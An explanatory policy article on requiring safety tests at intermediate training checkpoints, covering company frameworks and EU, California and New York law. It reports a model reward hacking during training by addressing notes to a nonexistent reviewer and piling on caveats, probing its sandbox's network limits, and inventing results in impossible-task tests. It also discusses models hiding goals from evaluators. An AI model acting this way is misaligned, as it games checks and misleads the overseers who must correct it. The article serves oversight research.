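# Should oversight require safety tests at intermediate checkpoints while frontier AI models are being trained?

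## Training runs, checkpoints and the tests in question

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train each one on thousands of specialised chips in a run that can last months. The run produces the model's weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so testers can load it and give it tasks long before training ends.

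Most safety testing happens on the finished model, shortly before customers get it. Some researchers want regulators or company policies to require tests on intermediate checkpoints as well. They worry that a model can do harm, or reach people who would misuse it, while it is still being trained. Skeptics reply that unfinished models are poorly suited to testing and that every test takes time.

### One model from pretraining to release

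Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because Anthropic published two long documents about it on April 7, 2026, the day it announced the model. The *System Card* (2026) reports the tests, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that the model will take harmful actions on its own.

Developers can start testing before a training run begins. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) advised them to examine earlier and smaller models first and use the results to forecast what the planned run would produce.

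A training run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Mythos Preview's pretraining data came from the public internet, other datasets and the output of other models. A checkpoint from this stage can continue a passage but does not yet reliably do what a user asks. Testers can still measure its perplexity, meaning how well it predicts the next piece of text, on scientific or technical writing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, lists perplexity among the early signs of growing ability and warns that ordinary benchmarks may provide little information at this stage.

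Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. A rollout is the record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning and actions. Anthropic saved checkpoints (which it calls "snapshots") of Mythos Preview at various points in training and regularly ran automated tests of the model's behaviour throughout.

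Those tests suggested a large jump in ability. With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training showed it was ready. This time Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours, gave only a small group access, and ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The assessments found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use on February 24.

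Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview while staff used early versions of it. When those versions behaved recklessly inside the company, Anthropic added new RL tasks to discourage such behavior. Use and training overlapped for at least part of the six weeks between February 24 and the announcement. A rule requiring tests before use would have set a deadline six weeks earlier than one requiring them before release.

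Anthropic gave the finished model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. It later released another model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with extra safeguards against misuse. Fable 5 shares the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated June 9, covers both. Anthropic says it generally tests several checkpoints to judge dangerous abilities, and considers the release candidates together with the trends it saw during training.

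### Why developers save checkpoints anyway

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware breaks. The chips in a large run work in lockstep, so one failed GPU (graphics processing unit, a widely used kind of training chip) can halt the whole job, which then resumes from the latest checkpoint (*MoFa*, 2025). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the training of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

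The best interval between checkpoints balances the time spent saving against the work lost when a run fails. If each save takes time δ, the developer saves every T hours, and failures occur every M hours on average, then saving takes up a share δ/T of the run. Lost work takes up a share of about T/(2M), because a failure occurs on average halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest when T = √(2δM). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 GPUs, used a failure interval of 56.2 hours and reported a save every 2.2 hours in one stage, which implies an expected loss of about 2% of the run. Saving took less than 0.6%.

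Bigger clusters fail more often. For about 100,000 GPUs, *PHOENIX* (2026) cites figures of a failure roughly every 18 minutes and a checkpoint every 100 steps, which is every 33 minutes at some 20 seconds per step. Because failures would happen more often than saves, *PHOENIX* proposes swapping in replacements while the job runs instead of restarting it. Saving every 33 minutes, a two-month run would write some 2,600 checkpoints. Training therefore already produces the copies a testing rule would need, but far more than anyone could examine closely, so the rule has to specify which ones count.

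Checkpoints also let developers compare variants. A team can start two runs from the same checkpoint, change the data in one, and see what difference it makes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from every stage of training so that outsiders can do this kind of work too.

Checkpoints also let a developer return to an earlier version of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from the Mythos Preview run. In February the company noticed reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a checkpoint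 from before the behavior began, and changed the training tasks.

### Four kinds of check

People who argue about testing "during training" often have different activities in mind.

In a checkpoint evaluation, testers run a separate test of capability or behaviour on a saved copy of the model before training has finished. Anthropic's automated audit is a good example. In its full form, a second model investigates the copy in 2,300 sessions, drawn from a list of about 1,150 scenarios, and a third model scores the results on several dozen measures. Because the testers choose the scenarios, they can test the model in situations that did not arise in training.

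Training monitoring reviews the rollouts that RL already produces in enormous numbers, so it needs no separate test. The developer mostly has another model read them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand rollouts, had an older model summarise them and rate how worrying each one looked, and had researchers go through summaries at many points in the run. They found that the model tried to get round the network restrictions of its training environment in about 0.05% of attempts. An audit of 2,300 sessions would catch a behaviour that rare about once, even if the sessions resembled the training tasks. However, rollouts show only what the model does on training tasks, and the model reading them can miss problems. When Anthropic tried a key component of its monitoring on known reward hacks, that component detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them a severe issue.

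A pre-deployment evaluation, the familiar kind, tests the version that the developer means to put into use, or one very close to it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the first years of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's process: automated tests that take a few days, then one to two weeks of work with more human effort if those raise concern, then several weeks of expert probing, sometimes with trials on human participants. Much of the confusion here comes from the word "deployment". Anthropic's 24-hour window came before internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, so the testing was a pre-deployment evaluation in that sense. It was also a checkpoint evaluation, because training continued afterwards.

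The newest term is the training-run assessment, which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposed in July 2026. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a review of the whole of post-training. The review would cover checkpoints tested along the run and the training data, meaning the example answers the model learned from, the RL tasks and the rollouts. It would also cover the developer's own decisions, including what problems it saw at a given point and what it changed in response. Checkpoint evaluations are therefore only one part of a training-run assessment, and a developer could run many of them without coming close to a full assessment. Apollo proposed the assessment because it fears that a model covertly pursuing its own goals might show signs of this midway through training but learn to hide them by the end.

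### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished tests of a model's capability (what it is able to do) from tests of its propensity (what it is inclined to do).

Capture-the-flag exercises, which the AI Security Institute uses extensively, measure capability. The tester hides a "flag" in a target computer system, gives the model a set of tools, and records whether it finds the flag. The exercises do not measure whether the model would break into a system unasked.

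Anthropic ran one test of propensity on Mythos Preview by giving it ordinary office tasks at a computer that the testers had made impossible, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. Any competent model could invent an email and forward it. The test measures whether the model does so or reports the problem to the user. Mythos Preview cheated in this way substantially less often than its predecessors.

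A model's inclinations can improve while its growing capabilities make it riskier overall. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's inclinations better than those of earlier models on every test that isolated them, but still judged the overall risk higher because a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. A requirement to test only capabilities or only inclinations would have given a misleading picture of this model.

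A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, for which the AI Security Institute lists the usual methods: better prompts, adjusted settings, extra training on similar tasks, software tools around the model, and ways past the safeguards that would make it refuse. Developers can make part of this easier by giving testers a version without safeguards, as Anthropic does internally. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much effort is enough depends on who might misuse the model and what resources they would have. Heavy elicitation can defeat the purpose of a propensity test, which is to learn what the model does without being pushed. All of this is harder on a checkpoint than on a finished model, for reasons that need a separate section.

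### What it would mean to require a test

"Require" can also mean several things. Anthropic's 24-hour window helps to distinguish them, because it was an actual gate with a specific date.

Anthropic imposed this duty on itself and could have dropped it. If a law imposed the same duty, the company could not drop it. People usually argue about who imposes a requirement, but deciding that settles little about the requirement's other parts.

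Anthropic ran the tests itself, using staff from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security. Apollo Research describes two ways an outsider could run such tests. The outsider can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its own checkpoints and receive the rollouts, or it can query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Apollo considers direct access strictly more useful. Direct access also gives an outsider more contact with a valuable, unreleased model.

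The date of the window depended on when the first version fit for internal use was ready. Shevlane and colleagues instead had in mind tests at regular intervals during the run. A rule can require tests after a set amount of time or added computation, or when a warning sign appears. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who track indicators that take little effort to measure throughout training and start thorough tests when one of them jumps. Waiting for a warning sign saves effort on unremarkable runs, but its reliability depends on the indicators.

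The results went to Anthropic's research leadership, and the public could read a summary some weeks later. Under a different rule, the results might go immediately to a regulator, or to an outside reviewer who publishes a conclusion and keeps the details confidential.

A bad result would have kept the model out of the company's agentic tools, but the window did not block training itself. Shevlane and colleagues went further, proposing that sufficiently worrying results should pause the run while the developer studies the cause, changes its methods or settles for a smaller model. Short of stopping the run, a developer can tighten security for the rest of it, one of the responses the Frontier Model Forum mentions, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did in February.

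The question is whether a law, or a policy that the company cannot waive at will, should require a frontier developer to do three things: test checkpoints for dangerous capabilities and propensities at trigger points fixed in advance, show the results to someone outside the team training the model, and hold back further training or internal use until someone with the authority to refuse permission has judged the results. A lenient version would let the developer choose the tests and dates and judge the results, and would require only that it write these down. A strict version, which Shevlane and colleagues foresaw for "mature governance regimes", could require an outside auditor or regulator to approve a potentially risky run before it goes ahead.

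## What company safety frameworks promise about testing during training

A safety framework is an AI developer's written plan for finding dangerous abilities in its models and responding if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each published a framework with a numerical rule for when the next round of tests was due, even in the middle of a training run. All three have since dropped those rules. They still test models during development, but they now decide when.

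### The first schedules

Anthropic set its schedule first, in September 2023, promising to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data, so a training method that is twice as efficient doubles it even on the same chips. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from new tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which may barely raise effective compute. In December 2023, OpenAI said it would test at every twofold increase and after major algorithmic breakthroughs. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it was aiming to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

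These multiples are of little use without a safety buffer, a margin between the level at which tests should raise an alarm and the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy set the buffer at sixfold. Suppose a model trained with effective compute C raises no alarm. If the buffer is sixfold, the model cannot become dangerous before 6C, and the developer will test it again at 4C. With a threefold buffer, the model could pass at C, become dangerous at 3C and continue training until the next test at 4C. The buffer therefore has to be at least as large as the interval between tests. The developer also has to be able to measure the buffer, which proved to be the harder requirement.

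### How many tests a multiple brings

If a test is due at every r-fold increase in effective compute, the number of tests is floor(ln(C₁/C₀) / ln r), where C₀ is the effective compute of the last model tested, C₁ is that of the new model when its training ends, and "floor" means rounding down. For a hundredfold increase, the three companies' multiples give 6, 3 and 2 tests (6.6, 3.3 and 2.6 before rounding).

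| Test due at every | Tests in a hundredfold increase | Point in the run at which they fall | Months between tests if effective compute grows ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold increase (OpenAI, 2023) | 6 | 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% | 3.8 |
| Fourfold increase (Anthropic, 2023) | 3 | 4%, 16%, 64% | 7.6 |
| Sixfold increase (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 2 | 6%, 36% | 9.8 |

The third column assumes that a single run accounts for the whole increase and adds compute at a steady rate. The tests cluster near the start because each one needs r times the compute of the one before. In a 60-day run with a fourfold trigger, they would fall on about days 2, 10 and 38, with none in the last three weeks. A trigger based only on compute could therefore miss much of post-training, which comes last.

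A hundredfold jump in one run is also a generous assumption. A run that ends below r times the last tested model triggers no tests during training, and companies already test their models before release, which resets C₀ each time. If a company got almost the same growth from five successive models, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the last, and tested each before release, a fourfold or sixfold trigger would never require a test during training. A twofold trigger would require one per run. The more often a company releases models, the fewer tests a compute trigger requires between releases, which is odd for a rule meant to keep up with progress.

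The last column uses an illustration from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, or ninefold together. At that pace a fourfold increase takes more than seven months, so Anthropic's three-month rule would have come due first. If progress ran at twice the rate, which Anthropic defines as two years' growth in one (81-fold), a fourfold increase would take 3.8 months, and the compute trigger would come due before a six-month rule.

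Calendar rules have their own weakness, because models improve more between tests when progress speeds up. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures "time horizons", the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from November 2026, puts their doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between tests three months apart, and by about 3.2 between tests six months apart. A model with a horizon of 27 hours, about the best that METR reported for public models, would be followed by one with a horizon of about 48 hours after three months or 86 hours after six. In March 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months over the preceding six years. At that pace, time horizons grew about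 as much in six months as they now do in three.

### How the numbers disappeared

Within a year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the delay had improved the tests by letting staff get more out of the model. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing".

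Anthropic's complaint about the deadline had some substance, although missing it by three days and then doubling it invites cynicism. The company also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. More frequent testing does not help when the tests lack these techniques.

The same review undermined the case for the buffer. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it conceded that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The October 2024 policy kept the fourfold interval but dropped the fixed buffer, which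 had been the basis for considering that interval safe.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold figure with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly". OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in April 2025, explaining that it was now improving models more often without large new training runs and had built automated tests to keep up. That is a good reason to stop tying tests to compute, but it hardly justifies having no schedule, since models that improve more often need testing more often.

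By the end of 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the three that still gave numbers for how often it would test. Such numbers were unusual. That December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On the criterion for how often a company commits to testing, Anthropic scored 100% because it specified intervals in both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less, and the other three scored in between.

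Another criterion measured whether companies account for improvements made after the main training, through fine-tuning or better tools. The highest score was 50%, reached by Anthropic and Microsoft. Microsoft had promised to test again at least every six months to account for such improvements. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

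Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not the quality of the promised tests or whether anyone carried them out. A company that tested every week but promised nothing would score zero on frequency. This limitation matters less when deciding whether to require tests, because an outsider can hold a company only to what it has promised. California law now allows fines when a large developer breaks its own framework, which gives companies one more reason to promise tests "as appropriate" rather than at specific intervals.

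### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's perfect score for frequency lasted about two months. Version 3 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day the company opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. The new version removed the testing schedule and a much better-known promise.

Until then Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research centre, traces the commitment to the first version, in which Anthropic agreed to pause if its models reached the next capability level before the matching protections were ready. The commitment was never quite absolute. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause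 from the 2025 text under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had already built something equally dangerous without such safeguards.

In version 3, Anthropic attributes the withdrawal to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

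This is a serious argument about stopping, but it applies much less to testing. A company that tests its checkpoints at fixed points and publishes the results does not hand the lead to a competitor unless the tests are slow enough to delay the training run. Anthropic gives a different reason for dropping detailed rules on evaluation, saying it cannot yet specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But a rule can set when a test happens without specifying what the test contains. Anthropic had done this since October 2024, when it stopped using a prescribed list of evaluations but kept the fourfold trigger.

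### Testing during training today

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, is organised around Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Each report describes the risks as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and must include capability and alignment evaluation results for each. The policy sets no schedule for testing checkpoints, and a model could begin and finish training between two reports. Anthropic does plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data or methods that conflict with its published principles for how its models should behave. The policy lists this monitoring of training among its responses to AI that can automate research.

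Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, makes only a loose commitment on checkpoints. Google undertakes to manage risk "as appropriate, throughout the model development process, on various checkpoints or versions". It commits more firmly to a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, except in low-risk cases such as release to a small group of trusted testers. For later versions, Google first checks whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment. It makes this check on checkpoints "upon the completion of a post-training run", which means the end products of such runs, not copies saved partway through.

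Google has kept a safety buffer. It sets "alert thresholds" below its most serious capability levels to flag a model that might reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. The right size for this buffer depends on how much a model can improve before that assessment, but Google has not fixed when the assessment will take place. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

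Under the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff compare a model under development with a set of similar models and track the abilities that would matter in a catastrophe. They use these indicators "as triggers for further evaluations as capabilities develop". For example, once a model reaches a certain standard in coding, Meta would typically test whether it poses a cybersecurity risk. This avoids the bunching problem of a compute trigger, because the tests come when the model changes. However, Meta gives no numbers for the triggers and has no fixed set of evaluations, so an outsider could not tell whether a test was overdue.

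OpenAI's framework of April 2025 combines automated tests the company can run often with slower, more thorough ones, and it sets no numerical interval between tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's practice by stage. It lists containment in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) as the main protection during research, and it lists alignment testing under internal deployment.

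OpenAI's framework may soon change. On August 18, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising it. OpenAI was responding to a security incident during model testing and to signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the framework's highest capability threshold, in cybersecurity. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished revision by early December, which would leave the 2025 text in force.

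xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the weakest commitments of the five in 2025. Stelling and colleagues gave it 5%, the lowest of all twelve companies, on the group of criteria that includes testing frequency. That group also covers security and safeguards against misuse, so the score is only a rough guide to what xAI promised about tests.

### Use inside the company

The frameworks differ widely on whether a model has to pass tests before the company's own staff can use it.

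OpenAI's framework is the most direct. The 2025 text requires the company to assess models it plans to release, as well as significant agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability.

Google's framework sets conditions on internal deployment only for some risks. When a model reaches one of the framework's levels for automating AI research or for misalignment, Google must bring the risk down to an acceptable level before external deployment and before "high-risk internal deployment". For misuse, which covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, it requires safeguards on use only before external deployment. The distinction makes sense if the danger comes from outside users, who can't access an internal model, but less sense if it comes from a malicious employee.

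Google's restriction on internal use takes effect only if someone has already found that the model reached the level in question, but the only full assessment with a firm deadline is due before external deployment. A model could therefore be in heavy internal use for months before that assessment is due. Google may well test it earlier, under its general promise to do so "as appropriate".

Meta lists internal deployment among the kinds of deployment it plans for, and it requires senior approval before deployment. Taken literally, this means a model needs senior approval before Meta's own staff can use it. But the early check that Meta describes in detail applies to trials with a limited share of its product users. Meta promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with summaries to the authorities "as appropriate", but these assessments could easily come after staff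 have started using the model.

Anthropic mostly reports on internal use after it has begun. If it determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination. The rule covers misalignment and automated research, but not biological weapons. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to deploy still seems reasonable.

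In practice Anthropic does more than this. The 24-hour window for Mythos Preview was a real gate, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process". Under the policy, when a Risk Report describes a risk mitigation that is in place, Anthropic must either keep to it or report noteworthy deviations. If the internal review counts as a mitigation, Anthropic can still drop it but must say so.

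### After a bad result

OpenAI makes the most explicit commitment to stop development. Its 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the lower High threshold, safeguards must be in place before deployment. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 50% for these commitments because it had not said what would happen to models already in use, but no company scored higher. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and continued preparing the model for release. This is compatible with the framework, which requires a halt only until adequate safeguards are specified.

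Meta makes a similar promise. If its tests show that a model would substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes it has identified, it will develop or deploy the model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". This threshold is stricter than the one in Meta's earlier framework, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, applied only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, Meta's model could have been exempt if a rival's model was equally dangerous.

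At Google, an alert leads to a further assessment and then a response plan. Most plans will involve stronger safeguards, but if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the dangerous level, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the threshold was badly set, but it leaves the decision to people who might want to continue training. Google also states that its safeguards on use are not a condition for "further development". Before training continues, however, Google must either protect the weights to the recommended level or judge the existing protection adequate. It may judge the protection adequate partly because it matches what other companies do for similar models.

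xAI's 2025 text left the most room. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considers the risks "material and unjustifiable".

Anthropic now has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither rule covers the ordinary case in a close race, where several companies are near the frontier and at least one is careless. In that case, the chief executive and the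 officer responsible for the policy weigh the risks against the benefits. If their argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

Anthropic remains free to do more, as it clarified in April 2026 after readers of version 3 asked, and it has done so. It suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing that pause, chief executive Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He asks instead for legislation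 that would include testing, auditing and limits on speed, and describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary ones that it hopes to formalise over time. Anthropic had not yet written them into its policy by December 2, when it still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

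## What laws and official codes require before release

No EU, California or New York law, and no US federal rule, requires developers to run a particular test at a particular point in training. The EU comes closest, with a code of practice under which developers run light tests during development at points they choose. The California and New York laws require companies to write down how they assess risk and to follow what they wrote. US federal policy focuses on the last month before a developer releases a model outside the company.

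### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties apply to models released since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission could begin enforcing the duties on August 2, 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual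 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act sets no testing schedule. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market, so a company that trained a dangerous model and never offered it in Europe would be hard to regulate under the Act. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Once a company offers the model in Europe, the Commission can presumably ask how it managed the training run.

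The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs the Code to write a framework that names and justifies the "trigger points" at which it will run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests. The Code suggests defining these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, among other things. The lighter evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, such as those on elicitation and the role of outside evaluators. If the results are worrying, the company must investigate further or start a full risk assessment early. Otherwise, the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market.

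A company that signs the Code must set trigger points, but it could set very few. A framework that named only the end of pretraining and the end of post-training would arguably fit the wording, although the company would have to justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A newcomer's framework could be due while its model is still in training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the Act's compute threshold, and the Code allows four more weeks to confirm the framework. Companies allocate compute before a run starts, so the framework could be due about six weeks after the newcomer commits to the run.

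Signatories to the Code also promise to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Taken literally, this means a bad enough result halfway through training would stop the run. The company decides what counts as acceptable, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it must do so in advance and cannot adjust its tolerance when a release decision comes up. The criteria must include a safety margin for later gains in capability and for weak elicitation, but the Code gives no figure for this margin, whereas Anthropic's old buffer was sixfold. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again, but the list of required steps does not mention pausing training.

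The AI Office will normally see the results of light tests only in the Model Report, which is due before release. In that report, the company must include every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk and explain how it decided to proceed with development. The AI Office therefore gets a good record of the training run, but receives it too late to affect the run.

The Code is voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so by other means. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code alone, though it may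 consider promises made under the Code when setting the fine.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a code that requires trigger points, but their public frameworks contain no numerical schedule. This is consistent with the code, because a trigger point can be a stage of development with no number attached. Signatories also give the AI Office an unredacted framework, which may contain trigger points missing from the public version.

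### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States and contrasts it with SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down before they began training it. SB 53 sets no conditions for starting or continuing a training run.

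SB 53 mainly requires "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other topics, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risk from internal use (Mayer Brown, 2025). The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. This review is the closest SB 53 comes to a check before internal use, and the company decides what it consists of.

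The bill also has a separate reporting duty for internal use. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another schedule. The state therefore receives a summary of whatever the company chose to assess. Three months is also long enough that Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use before its announcement could have fallen entirely between two summaries.

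SB 53 does not specify any tests. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at release, and a large developer's report must include the results of the risk assessments done under its own framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must also disclose any involvement of outside evaluators. If a company's framework does not include checkpoint tests, the company would have none to report.

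The statute's definitions cover an earlier stage than these duties do. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says a catastrophic risk can arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could happen during training, and the developer would have to report it if it noticed, but SB 53 does not require developers to check for it.

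California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failure to follow a published framework. If a company published a single framework for both California and the EU that included its European trigger points, skipping a test at one of those points could bring a fine in California. However, companies do not have to use the same document for both jurisdictions, and their lawyers may well advise against it.

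### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

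New York's frontier AI law now largely requires developers to have a framework. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of requirements, under which large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the law closely tracks California's SB 53 but differs in a few important ways. For example, companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. Financial regulators are used to examining companies between crises, so New York may end up supervising developers more closely than California does under a similar law, though it is too early to tell.

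| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Written framework | Yes, under the Code | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Risks from internal use | Use so far described in the report due before release | Summary to the state, by default every three months | Modelled on California |
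| Tests before release | Required by the Act | Those in the company's framework | Those in the company's framework |
| Tests during training | Light tests at points the company chooses, under the Code | None specified | None specified |
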